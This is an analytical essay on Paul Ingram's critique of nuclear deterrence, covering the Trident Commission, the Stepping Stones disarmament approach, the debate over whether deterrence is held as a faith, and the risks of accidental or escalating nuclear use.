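# Paul Ingram's critique of nuclear deterrence and its catastrophic risks

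## Nuclear deterrence and Paul Ingram's work on it

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of threatening to use nuclear weapons, either in retaliation or first, to prevent an attack or some other unwanted act. The nine states that have nuclear weapons, and many of their allies, treat deterrence as a foundation of their security. Paul Ingram, a British specialist in nuclear policy, has spent most of his career arguing against the practice, often alongside the people who run it. He argues that governments treat deterrence as a faith, that it rests on questionable assumptions, and that its failure could end civilisation as we know it.

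### The logic of the threat

Suppose one state wants a strip of its neighbour's territory. The neighbour has nuclear weapons and announces that it would respond to an invasion with a nuclear strike on the invader's cities. This threat can prevent the war only if the neighbour is able to deliver the strike, the would-be invader's leaders believe it would do so (specialists call this credibility), and those leaders weigh what they stand to gain against what they stand to lose.

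Suppose leaders value the territory at 10 units and the loss of their cities at 10,000. If they simply multiply the loss by its likelihood, they will not invade as long as they put the chance of retaliation above one in a thousand. A large part of deterrence's appeal is that a threat this severe seems to need very little credibility.

A threat can become less credible as the punishment grows. If the invader also has nuclear weapons, a neighbour that destroys its cities over a strip of land invites the destruction of its own, so the invader may conclude that the chance of retaliation is close to nil. *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy* (Ingram, 2021) borrows evidence from criminology that would-be offenders respond to a high chance of getting caught and losing what they hoped to gain, while the severity of the punishment has little demonstrable effect. Ingram infers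 that denying an aggressor its objective probably deters better than threatening it with extreme punishment. The analogy is loose, since criminals don't face anything comparable to national destruction. Ingram doesn't doubt deterrence in general, and he calls the claim that threats can affect decisions "so obvious it does not need evidence".

Ingram and Downman (2019) argue in *Stepping Stones to Disarmament* that what stability there was between the United States and the Soviet Union came from each side's acceptance that it could not disarm the other with a first strike, because enough weapons would survive to hit back. They also argue that more than seven decades without nuclear use have created a taboo that makes the threat harder to believe. Governments that rely on deterrence therefore resist anything that might deepen doubts about their resolve, including many of the steps that disarmament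 requires. In much of his later work, Ingram tries to get around this problem.

The neighbour in the example was threatening first use, which means using nuclear weapons before anyone else does. Of the five nuclear powers recognised by the main nuclear treaty, only China has pledged never to do this. Britain, which has made no such pledge, relies on Trident, a system of submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The Royal Navy has kept at least one armed submarine on patrol at all times since the late 1960s, on the reasoning that a hidden vessel would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. In *A Progressive Nuclear Policy*, Ritchie and Ingram identified the requirement for constant patrols as the main barrier to changing how Britain operates its nuclear force.

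Nearly every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Parties without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), commit to negotiating in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Many governments lost patience with the pace of progress, and in 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

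### From protest to systems thinking

In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2022), a profile from the Cambridge research centre he later joined, Ingram recalled feeling the threat of nuclear war viscerally and starting out as a teenage anti-nuclear campaigner in the early 1980s. In the 1990s he took part in demonstrations and non-violent direct action against British and American deployments. He wrote in 2021 that he had been so sure of being right that "it did not even matter to me whether it was effective".

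Teaching led Ingram to change his approach to activism. According to his CSER profile, he taught systems approaches at the Open University during the 1990s and later to senior officials at Britain's National School of Government. Systems thinking is the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another, so that a hard push in one place often provokes a reaction elsewhere. Ingram taught that leaders change organisations more effectively when they bring many perspectives into their decisions. In *What is BASIC thinking?*, written for a peace movement newspaper, Ingram (2014) recalled that a course participant who knew of his activism asked how he practised this himself. He admitted that he fell short and resolved to work differently.

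By then he was running, or about to run, the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank that works for nuclear disarmament. He was its director from 2007 to 2019. He then moved to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. The European Leadership Network's *Paul Ingram* profile lists him as a research affiliate there.

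### The Trident Commission

Ingram began his first large test of the new method in 2011, when he set up the Trident Commission to examine whether Britain should replace its ageing nuclear submarines. Several members had helped to run the policy they were reviewing. A former Labour defence secretary, a former Conservative foreign secretary and a former Liberal Democrat leader co-chaired the commission. The other five members were two former diplomats, a former chief of the defence staff, a historian and the astronomer Martin Rees.

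Beach (2011), in *Evidence submitted to the Trident Commission*, summarised the official argument that if Britain gave up its nuclear weapons, a hostile nuclear state could threaten British vital interests, or at least stop Britain from intervening abroad.

In July 2014 the commissioners concluded that Britain should keep a nuclear capability. According to BASIC's *Trident Commission*, a summary of the findings, they reasoned that a nuclear attack or sustained blackmail would do so much damage that giving up the means to counter it would be imprudent, even if the chances looked slim. They also saw no benefit in replacing Trident with another system. According to The Conversation's *Trident report just the start of the debate on UK nuclear future*, they had three scenarios in mind: a threat from Russia or another heavily armed nuclear state, a threat from a smaller nuclear state that had acquired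 global reach, and a future weapon of mass destruction, perhaps biological, on a similar scale. They could not agree on how likely each scenario was, how much British weapons would help, or whether a submarine must always be on patrol.

The test they applied, as quoted by Naval Technology, was whether there was "more than a negligible chance" that nuclear weapons would play a decisive part in defending Britain and its allies. This is a very low threshold, and arguments against the weapons can meet it too, because a more than negligible chance of an accident, or of deterrence failing in a crisis, has stakes at least as high.

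Ingram was more interested in the arguments that the commissioners rejected. Jenkins listed four: that Britain's international status depends on the weapons, that they deter terrorists or chemical and biological attacks by hostile states, that they are a general insurance against an uncertain future, and that they shield British forces intervening overseas. Tony Blair's government had favoured the insurance argument. The commissioners also would not let jobs in the submarine industry decide the matter.

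Ingram did not share the commissioners' conclusion. BASIC's *The Trident Commission* (2014) made clear that the report was the commissioners' own and did not necessarily reflect BASIC's opinions. Ingram called it "a rather weak case" for investing in another generation of nuclear weapons. He doubted that Britain would ever face such a threat alone or that an adversary would believe Britain would fire, and he asked whether the money might do more good against more likely dangers. In BASIC's *Beyond the Trident Commission Report*, he added that British nuclear weapons make no significant contribution to European security.

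Ingram convened the commission although it would probably disagree with him. He argued that persuading its members to call for Britain to disarm alone would have achieved little, because critics would have dismissed them as naive or inconsistent and the politicians he wanted to reach would have carried on as before. In his view, a report from insiders that discarded the weaker arguments would at least show which ones remained. Ritchie (2014), his former co-author, complained that the analysis seemed "predicated upon prior assumptions on what is politically acceptable", and that the commissioners had missed the chance to bring those assumptions into the open.

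British policy has since moved away from what Ingram hoped for. In 2021 the government raised the limit on its nuclear arsenal, became more secretive about it and widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons against states without them. Brixey-Williams (2024) reported in *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* that Labour returned to power in 2024 with an "unshakeable" commitment to nuclear deterrence. Ingram credits the commission with opening up a polarised debate, but any effect on decisions is hard to find.

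### The Stepping Stones Approach

The next attempt took the same idea into diplomacy. Between 2016 and 2018 Germany organised a series of meetings on negative security assurances, which are promises by nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Most of the nuclear powers attach exceptions to these promises. Ingram suggested asking them to narrow the exceptions a little at a time, and came to think that the same tactic could work across the whole disarmament agenda. With colleagues at BASIC and Swedish diplomats he turned it into a method with five steps:

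1. **Visions.** Participants describe the world they would like to see, and hold the vision lightly, as a guide and not a manifesto.
2. **Analysis and acceptance.** They study the situation as it is, including the reasons that nuclear-armed governments give for their weapons.
3. **Proposals and dialogue.** They put modest ideas to the states with power and invite them to improve on these. Ingram counts a counter-proposal as a success.
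4. **Early, modest action.** Somebody does something small and concrete, usually a nuclear-weapon state.
5. **Review.** Everyone looks at what happened, adapts, and goes round again.

With no first use, for example, the vision would be a pledge by all the nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons first. Acceptance means recognising that Japan, which relies on American protection, has opposed such a change for fear that it would signal weak resolve, and that military planners put little trust in peacetime promises. As a smaller step, a government could declare that the sole purpose of its nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear use or threats. The nuclear powers could also explore together what a no-first-use pledge would mean for their forces, plans and exercises.

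The second step is the contentious one, and Ingram's reasons for it are mostly practical. Only the states that have nuclear weapons can dismantle them, and outsiders have little power to make them do so. Ingram draws on the Harvard researchers Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey, who found that people often fail to change because of hidden commitments to the way things are. For nuclear weapons, this means finding out what officials believe the weapons do for them, then looking for a less dangerous way to get the same benefit. In *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy*, a book chapter with the same title as the earlier report, Ingram (2024) named some of the officials' assumptions: that nuclear threats deter in a way nothing else can, that the risk is acceptable, and that rivals will go to extremes for an advantage. On this view, officials who feel under attack will defend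 such assumptions rather than examine them.

Ingram reports that some officials in the nuclear-weapon states think reducing the role of nuclear weapons while rivalry is growing would look like weakening resolve and so embolden an aggressor. They say relations must improve before disarmament can proceed. Ingram thinks small reductions in reliance on the weapons can themselves improve relations. He admits that the disagreement is serious and that dialogue will not end it.

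### Criticism from the abolitionists

The harshest criticism has come from other supporters of disarmament, and Ingram devoted a chapter of the 2021 report to it. Some abolitionists saw the approach as a return to the step-by-step diplomacy that had already failed and had driven so many states to the TPNW. Some thought it drew attention and support away from that treaty. Ingram replied that the two are compatible, since a treaty banning the weapons can serve as a vision while diplomats work on smaller measures. He also denied that the agenda lacks ambition. NPT members had agreed on 13 steps in 2000 and 64 actions in 2010, and the problem was that they had not carried them out.

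A more damaging charge is that the nuclear powers have never been serious about giving up deterrence, so anyone who negotiates with them is being tricked. Ingram agrees that they have at times acted in bad faith and that they never seriously considered abandoning deterrence, even when the Cold War ended. He still defends negotiation, arguing that the alternative is a contest of power, which the weaker side will lose.

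Others want to shame the nuclear powers, and object that "acceptance" gives deterrence undeserved legitimacy. Ingram answers that shame works only where people broadly agree on what counts as wrongdoing, and that it otherwise hardens positions. He adds that listening to officials does not oblige anyone to give up their own view.

These replies give stronger reasons to think that pressure might fail than to think that patience would succeed. Ingram and Downman wanted steps that would not reduce a state's strategic security or require relations to improve first, and they thought much of the steps' value lay in signalling a credible intent to go further. The difficulty with this design is that a government with no intention of disarming could take such steps just as easily.

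### What has come of it

In 2019 Sweden presented the approach to NPT members, and sixteen states without nuclear weapons formed the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament based on it. The group included American allies such as Germany and Japan as well as supporters of the TPNW. Their foreign ministers met four times in the first two years, which Ingram considered an achievement in itself.

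Speaking on a panel in 2023, Ingram said the initiative had been partially successful in raising the issues but had had "zero success in terms of implementing anything at all yet", though he remained hopeful. The coalition has since shrunk. Fourteen members submitted the Stockholm Initiative's *Stepping up efforts* (2024) to an NPT meeting, without Indonesia and New Zealand. By the time of the Stockholm Initiative's *Steps to strengthen negative security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon States* (2025), Argentina had also left and thirteen members remained. Ingram had first tried out the idea on that paper's subject, negative security assurances, almost a decade earlier.

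Members of the NPT hold a conference every few years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime" and said a very important reason for it was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States had insisted on the sentence (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

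Blaming the Stepping Stones Approach for this would be unfair. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributed the deadlock to a single regional dispute, as in 2015, over a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, but Viet reported difficulties with more than one section of the text. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The treaty's members have not all agreed on a disarmament programme since 2010, and every nuclear-armed state is modernising its arsenal.

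## Is nuclear deterrence held as a faith?

In *Moving to nuclear zero* (2013), Ingram gave fairly practical reasons why governments find nuclear disarmament so difficult: mistrust between them, the status that the weapons seem to bring, regional disputes, and the fear that states would abuse their military superiority in other areas. By 2024 he was putting more weight on belief. In *The extreme nature of nuclear deterrence* (2024), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Ingram and Ward Wilson wrote that many leaders profess a "shared faith" in nuclear deterrence, probably because they know of no alternative. (The byline is Ingram's alone, but a highlighted passage carries both names.) Wilson runs the group Realist Revolt and has been attacking the theory of deterrence since at least 2008.

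### Ingram and Wilson's case

Ingram and Wilson concede that nuclear threats can work. They may well have kept Russia from attacking NATO members or the supply lines into Ukraine, and kept NATO from sending troops or enforcing a no-fly zone. Ingram and Wilson object to the risk of deterrence and to how its advocates reason about it.

A state that relies on deterrence has to show that it is ready to fight a nuclear war, so the policy carries some risk of nuclear war. Like no first use, proposals to reduce that risk keep meeting the objection that they would weaken the threat. Ingram and Wilson add that asking whether deterrence might fail catastrophically only makes its advocates more convinced. They don't explain why. Perhaps, because deterrence depends on fear, advocates hear a vivid account of nuclear war as a reason nobody would start one.

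Ingram and Wilson also argue that armed forces keep nuclear weapons in the belief that nothing else could do the same job, a belief the two writers call "dangerous and doubtful". They add that even successful deterrence damages relations between states. They wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to question the usefulness of deterrence together, in talks that China was about to chair.

Wilson goes further when he writes alone. In Realist Revolt's *Obviously True*, he recalled arguing that Japan surrendered in 1945 because the Soviet Union declared war, not because of the atomic bombs. Some supporters of nuclear weapons replied that deterrence was so obviously true that one case made no difference, instead of disputing the history. He concluded that their belief was "more like a religious faith". In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, Wilson called society's faith in deterrence "troubled"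 and "anguished", citing a Red Cross survey in which 58% of American millennials expected someone to detonate a nuclear weapon within ten years. But people who go along with the policy despite expecting a detonation seem more resigned to it than convinced by it.

Ingram has his own explanation for the belief. On a panel in 2023, he said that individualism and the assumption that people act from self-interest support concepts like nuclear deterrence. This fits poorly with Wilson's best-known essay, *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), which criticised deterrence theorists for assuming that leaders care about civilian deaths. A threat to cities might not deter a purely selfish leader who could shelter in a deep bunker. Derrin Culp noted in *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"* (2012) that some American officials in the Clinton and Bush years thought only a threat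 to their own lives could deter certain leaders. Deterrence needs an opponent who values something the threat can destroy, and a leader who loves their country meets that condition at least as well as a selfish one.

### Telling a faith from a judgement

Neither writer defines faith. A workable test is whether believers can say in advance what would lower their confidence. People who make a judgement under uncertainty may be very confident and may act without proof, as governments and families do every day, but some possible event would count against their judgement. People who hold a policy as a faith treat every event as either confirmation or irrelevant.

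British ministers have often talked in a way that fails this test. In 2007 Des Browne, then defence secretary and later a co-chair of the Trident Commission, said that Britain needed its deterrent "because it works", citing fifty years without nuclear use or a significant conflict between major powers. In *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, his evidence to a parliamentary committee, Ritchie quoted this as an example of unwarranted certainty. He also noticed that officials call Trident "the deterrent", a name that assumes the weapon has its desired effect. *Donald Trump's Challenge to Nuclear Orthodoxy*, published by Arms Control Wonk in 2016, accepts the elementary idea that fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack, but argues that true believers took on faith everything built on that idea to justify ever larger arsenals.

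Wilson thinks deterrence has plainly failed several times. Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. China entered the Korean War even though the United States had moved nuclear-capable bombers to Guam. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

Culp had answers to the last two. Nobody thought Britain would use nuclear weapons over the Falklands, so there was no credible threat to defy. Nobody has established what Egypt and Syria knew about Israel's arsenal, and they may have limited their aims because they feared it. Both answers are reasonable, since the theory has always required threats to be credible. But if defenders decide only after each attack that the threat didn't cover it, no attack can ever count as a failure of deterrence.

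To get around this problem, Culp proposed that deterrence has succeeded if the threat took attack off an adversary's list of viable options or made the adversary much more reluctant to consider it. Historians can look for evidence of either effect. Culp cited Christoph Bluth, a scholar at the University of Leeds, who argued that fear of nuclear retaliation, together with Stalin's death, led Soviet leaders to drop the doctrine that war with the capitalist states was inevitable. Documents from Moscow could prove Bluth wrong, so Bluth's claim is a judgement in the sense defined above.

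Other strategists also respond to evidence. In *Tailoring Deterrence*, Faris (2025) described a long American effort to fit threats to each opponent's values and perceptions, which would be pointless if the weapons deterred automatically. In June 2025 Ukraine's security services struck inside Russia with drones hidden in lorries near air bases. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay republished on the website Kritik Bakis, treated such attacks on a nuclear-armed state as a sign that the threat of nuclear retaliation is losing its force. The charge of faith is fair for Browne's remark and for the people who dismissed Wilson's history, but it doesn't fit everyone who defends deterrence.

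The people who dismissed Hiroshima as evidence may have been right to do so, but for the wrong reason. Culp pointed out that a government deciding whether to surrender, after years of war and more than a million military deaths, is in a very different position from one deciding whether to start a war.

### What kept the peace?

Browne's argument rested on the absence of war between the major powers. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, before China had nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a direct full-scale war. Deterrence could explain this, but so could other causes or luck.

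The case for deterrence starts with the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union. Culp observed that American officials considered preventive war in the early Cold War and that the Soviet Union was dissatisfied with the status quo for much of the period. He asked what held the two countries back, if not fear of nuclear war.

Ritchie collected some possible explanations for the peace other than nuclear deterrence. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the prospect of repeating the Second World War was frightening enough to deter war without nuclear weapons. The historian Michael Howard thought that war between major powers was already becoming unusable by 1914, and that nuclear weapons only added to an existing reluctance. George Kennan, the American diplomat who first set out the policy of containment, concluded in 1984 that Moscow would not have attacked Western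 Europe even if nuclear weapons had never existed. The great powers went to war in 1914 and again in 1939, which is a problem for Howard's argument. Mueller's argument has a similar problem, because the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Kennan's view is harder to dismiss, because if the Soviet leaders had no wish to invade, nuclear weapons were not what stopped them.

Luck differs from the other two explanations because it is compatible with either. Nuclear weapons might have made leaders more cautious while also exposing them to accidents they were lucky to survive.

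Decades without a great-power war are only weak evidence that nuclear deterrence works, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that deterrence makes such a war much less likely. They think that decades of peace had a 90% chance of happening if it does, and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because other things were also restraining the powers. Having seen the peace, they should raise their confidence to 60%. If they had seen a great-power war, they should have lowered it to 20%. Evidence can therefore bear on the belief, but the most informative evidence would be a war that everyone is trying to avoid. People in this position can seem to outsiders to hold the belief on faith even when they are reasoning well.

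Critics of deterrence also lack proof. Culp asked why a lack of proof that deterrence works should count for more than a lack of proof that it doesn't. This question is especially hard for Wilson, who writes that deterrence will certainly fail because fallible human beings run it. Another century of peace would not refute him, since he could put it down to luck. His argument also applies to disarmament, since fallible people would have to run a disarmed world as well.

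Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, accepted in his chapter of the Center for Global Security Research's *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023) that deterrence would eventually break down over an endless series of crises under fixed conditions. But he argued that conditions change, so people have to ask how large the risk is, over what period and compared with what. He thought all sides were "largely guessing" about the answers.

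Ingram is less dogmatic than Wilson on this question. In their 2024 commentary, he and Wilson left open whether, and how often, deterrence might fail. Ten years earlier, Ingram had described the choice over Trident as a matter of judgement, telling a reporter that it "comes down to a calculation" involving the weapons' value to national security (BASIC, 2014).

### Could other weapons do the job?

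If leaders cling to deterrence because they see no alternative, the critics need to offer one. Ingram and Wilson wrote that there are many other ways to deter, probably more credible than a nuclear threat, but they didn't name any. Ritchie and Ingram had mentioned a few in 2010, including conventional weapons launched from attack submarines and cyberattacks on an aggressor's leadership and economy, but they presented these as supplements to Trident.

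In the earlier example of the disputed territory, nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 10,000 units on the invader. Suppose a conventional response would inflict a loss of 100 units and is 90% certain, so the expected loss is 90. The conventional threat is then the stronger deterrent only if the invader puts the chance of nuclear retaliation below 0.9%. It might well do so in a quarrel over a strip of land, but it would be much less confident that the chance was so low if it were planning a nuclear attack on the neighbour's cities. Conventional weapons are therefore a plausible substitute for nuclear weapons in deterring limited aggression, but a much less plausible one in deterring nuclear attack.

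John Gower, a former Royal Navy officer who used to brief British prime ministers on nuclear weapons, makes roughly this distinction. Speaking alongside Ingram in 2023, he described using nuclear threats to deter biological, chemical or cyber attack as "strategic laziness". He had already criticised planning for nuclear warfighting in *The Dangerous Illogic of Twenty-First-Century Deterrence Through Planning for Nuclear Warfighting* (2018). But he expects the weapons to exist for at least another generation, and thinks deterring their first use, or any use, remains critical in the meantime. Ingram and Wilson did not answer this objection in their commentary.

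European debate has mostly moved away from them. The strategist Lawrence Freedman argued in 2025 that the war in Ukraine was giving British and French nuclear forces a larger role, and that they could fill it. According to The Independent's *Why the UK and Nato's nuclear threat 'isn't enough to deter Putin'*, the former British military chief Jock Stirrup called for a range of capabilities beyond nuclear weapons, but also wanted large exercises to show how a conflict might slide into nuclear war. Desmaele and Cooper (2026) are closer to Ingram. They describe much of the European discussion as based on a Cold War idea that deterrence requires credible options for nuclear escalation.

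Ford also doubts that eliminating nuclear weapons would end nuclear danger. He cited the economist Thomas Schelling, who feared that in a disarmed world any severe crisis would give states a reason to rebuild their arsenals, and that the first to succeed would coerce or attack the rest. Ford thinks supporters of disarmament have to show that a stable world without nuclear weapons is achievable. Ingram and Wilson proposed only that governments start questioning deterrence together, a much smaller step that needs much less proof.

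### A residue of poison

Most criticism of deterrence is about what happens when it fails, but Ingram and Wilson argue that it also does harm when it succeeds. If your neighbour threatens to kill your family and burn down your house, they write, you will struggle ever to trust or work with that person, even if nothing happens. States that threaten one another with annihilation likewise find it harder to cooperate on climate change, dangerous technologies or nuclear arms control. The nuclear powers also lose influence, because other states criticise them at every conference on nuclear non-proliferation. Pope Francis made much the same complaint in a 2022 letter, quoted in the Center for Global Security Research volume, which said that the balance of terror ends up "poisoning relationships between peoples".

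The neighbour analogy is persuasive, but the main example is weak. Ingram and Wilson suggest that Vladimir Putin's nuclear reminders in early 2022 are the root cause of European resentment towards him, even more than the destruction in Ukraine. The invasion alone seems enough to explain the resentment. They also say that analysts struggle to distinguish Putin's words from earlier implied threats, such as one that the British defence secretary Geoff Hoon made against Iraq in 2002. If similar words caused much less shock in Europe then, the reaction must depend heavily on who is making the threat and what else they are doing. Deterrence may well damage relations, but it doesn't make cooperation impossible, since Washington and Moscow negotiated major arms treaties during the Cold War while threatening to destroy each other.

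Ford disputes the moral side of the complaint. In *Russia, China, and the Challenges of Asymmetry in Nuclear Ethics* (2024), he called deterring war a "moral imperative" and said that giving up the means to deter nuclear-armed aggressors would be rather immoral. He admits that deterrence carries some risk of failure, but he weighs that risk against the lives it may save. In his 2023 chapter, he noted that the last time the world had no nuclear weapons, a conventional war killed about 60 million people.

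His defence depends on whether nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, which is disputed. If they did, some bad feeling between governments matters little by comparison. If Kennan was right that Moscow never wanted that war, the threats saved far fewer lives and the moral case is much weaker.

### A submarine always at sea

Britain's constant submarine patrols are a good case for applying the test for faith because Ingram examined their justification in detail. In their 2010 article, Ritchie and Ingram asked whether Britain must always keep one armed submarine at sea, leaving aside whether it should have nuclear weapons. They identified three assumptions behind the official answer.

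The first was that deterrence is credible only if Britain is certain it could retaliate after a surprise attack. Ritchie and Ingram replied that this mattered only if a surprise attack was a real possibility. Only Russia could carry one out, and they put the chance that it would near zero. An attacker would also have to be sure that no armed submarine was at sea, that it could destroy every British nuclear weapon, and that the United States and other allies would not respond. Irregular patrols would leave it unsure whether a submarine was at sea. They drew this argument from Michael Quinlan, a leading British defender of deterrence, who had written that even a modest chance of a huge penalty can deter.

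The second assumption was that if no submarine were on patrol, sending one out during a crisis might look like preparation for an attack. Ritchie and Ingram thought it could equally be a useful signal of resolve. They expected serious threats to develop slowly enough for Britain to adjust, and suggested making early sailings routine so that they would cause less alarm. This is the weakest of their replies, because it depends on a frightened adversary reading the signal as intended.

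The third assumption was that crews need constant patrols to keep up their skill and morale. Ritchie and Ingram answered that training at sea and attention from senior commanders could maintain both. They concluded that all three assumptions were open to serious question and that Britain should step back from continuous patrols. Managing with two or three new submarines instead of four could save up to £6 billion.

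Their central premise has since become less plausible. As prime minister, Keir Starmer described threats from Russia as serious and immediate, according to The Loop's *UK Strategic Defence Review*, and announced that Britain would join NATO's nuclear mission and buy jets able to carry out nuclear attacks. But Ritchie and Ingram had said that Britain could restore the patrols if relations deteriorated so far that a surprise attack became a serious possibility. By the test for faith, their position was a judgement, because they had said what would change their minds. Applied today, that judgement gives them less reason to end the patrols than it did in 2010.

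The officials they were arguing with had kept the patrols going through at least a decade in which, by the government's own account, Britain faced no major direct nuclear threat. The officials called this insurance against a remote possibility. This argument resembles a faith because it can justify the same policy at any level of danger, but it was not foolish, given how relations with Russia turned out. The navy had at times kept up continuous patrols with only two submarines, but only for several deployment cycles, so a government that had chosen the largest savings might have struggled to reverse its decision.

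## How likely is deterrence to fail?

Ingram and Wilson object that deterrence requires a readiness to fight a nuclear war, and that this readiness carries some risk of causing one. Schelling also saw this risk, but thought it made the threat work. Weiner explains Schelling's reasoning in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*. Two states that can destroy each other can't plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but either can let a crisis become so dangerous that a war might start even if nobody chose it. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

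In the earlier example of the disputed territory, the invader is deterred only if it believes the chance of retaliation is more than one in a thousand. A neighbour that creates such a chance by letting a crisis get out of control also puts itself at risk. It would do better to bluff, because the invader responds to the chance it perceives, which may be much higher than the real one. Deterrence therefore carries some risk of war, as Ingram and Wilson say, but we can't work out how much from the logic of the threat.

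### Routes to nuclear use

On the 2023 panel, Ingram described how Russian defeat in Ukraine could lead to nuclear use. If Russia kept losing and Vladimir Putin's position in Moscow weakened, Putin might run out of other options. Weiner cites experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that lend this some support. They suggest that people will take very risky gambles to avoid a loss, even when caution would serve them better.

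In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) writes that American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukrainian forces didn't reach Crimea in that offensive, so the estimate was never tested.

A leader in this position might hope to stop at one detonation. Bunn notes that leaders could believe a limited strike would save them from a devastating defeat, and that they could then deter the enemy from hitting back. This requires escalation control, the ability to keep a war limited once fighting or nuclear use has begun. Ingram doubts that anyone has it, and has warned of "likely cascade effects" if anyone used nuclear weapons. Weiner gives a reason for such doubts. A threat of annihilation works even if the two sides misunderstand each other a little, but a limited strike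 has to hurt the enemy enough to change its mind and not enough to provoke retaliation, and nobody knows how much that is.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay about the future of AI that considers war as a possible disruption, collected forecasts from this period. In October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, and a 1.6% chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine. If nuclear war could spread only after a detonation in Ukraine, these figures imply that roughly one such detonation in ten would lead to a wider nuclear war. About six weeks later another organisation, Good Judgment, put the chance of a detonation at 5%.

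Leaders might also mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Gower worries about missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, since the side under attack can't tell which is coming. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Pakistani government adviser who said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear. That is too little time for anyone to think carefully, though Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

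Accidents and false alarms are a further danger. In 1961 an American aircraft accidentally dropped hydrogen bombs over North Carolina, and Weiner thinks they probably should have detonated. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was wrong. Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe a report of an attack and order a launch, so Weiner goes too far in writing that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting one. But a false alarm would be much more dangerous during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack.

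Ingram said in 2023 that new technologies were making control of nuclear weapons more uncertain every month. Su and colleagues warn that AI could produce false alarms and officers might come to accept a machine's advice as their own judgement. Governments broadly agree that humans should control nuclear decisions, but they haven't defined which actions this covers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would hand the decision to a machine, but that AI makes people more likely to start a war by miscalculation.

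### Can Trident stay hidden?

Missile submarines make a crisis safer as long as nobody can find them, because a government that expects its weapons to survive has no reason to fire them early. Ingram (2025) argued on the website UnHerd that Britain may lose this advantage. Drones, sensors and the networks that link them are improving quickly, while Britain's new Dreadnought submarines have taken about 25 years to produce and are hard to redesign. He thought they could be redundant before their first patrol, which he expected in about 2032. He wrote that a crisis in which a prime minister feared losing the submarines "could feel like a use-it-or-lose-it situation".

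Researchers disagree about whether new technology will expose missile submarines. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues judged that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that navies would be able to detect the submarines. They expected efforts to hide the submarines to reduce the chance of detection only from "very likely" to "likely". In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening for a submarine's noise) would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez judged that a serious threat to the submarines was "highly unlikely" to appear in the coming decades.

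Sanchez's conclusion is easier to check because it concerns particular technologies, whereas Bradbury and colleagues forecast whole fields of science three decades ahead. Neither study supports Ingram's suggestion that the Dreadnoughts could be redundant before their first patrol. If Bradbury and colleagues are right, the danger would come near the end of the submarines' service, since the navy plans to use them until at least the late 2050s.

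The use-it-or-lose-it argument also assumes that an enemy could track the submarine continuously and sink it, not just detect it. Britain is unusually exposed because it may have only one armed submarine at sea, and losing it would mean losing every weapon on patrol. But a prime minister who fired first at Russia to avoid losing a submarine would be inviting a nuclear attack on Britain. Moving the submarine, sending out another or seeking a way out of the crisis would all be better choices. The temptation to fire first would be much stronger if the prime minister were already convinced that a Russian nuclear attack was coming.

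According to the UK government's *Dreadnought submarine programme*, Britain's constant patrols have gone undetected. The government may be right, but a rival that had found a submarine would have good reason to keep the discovery secret.

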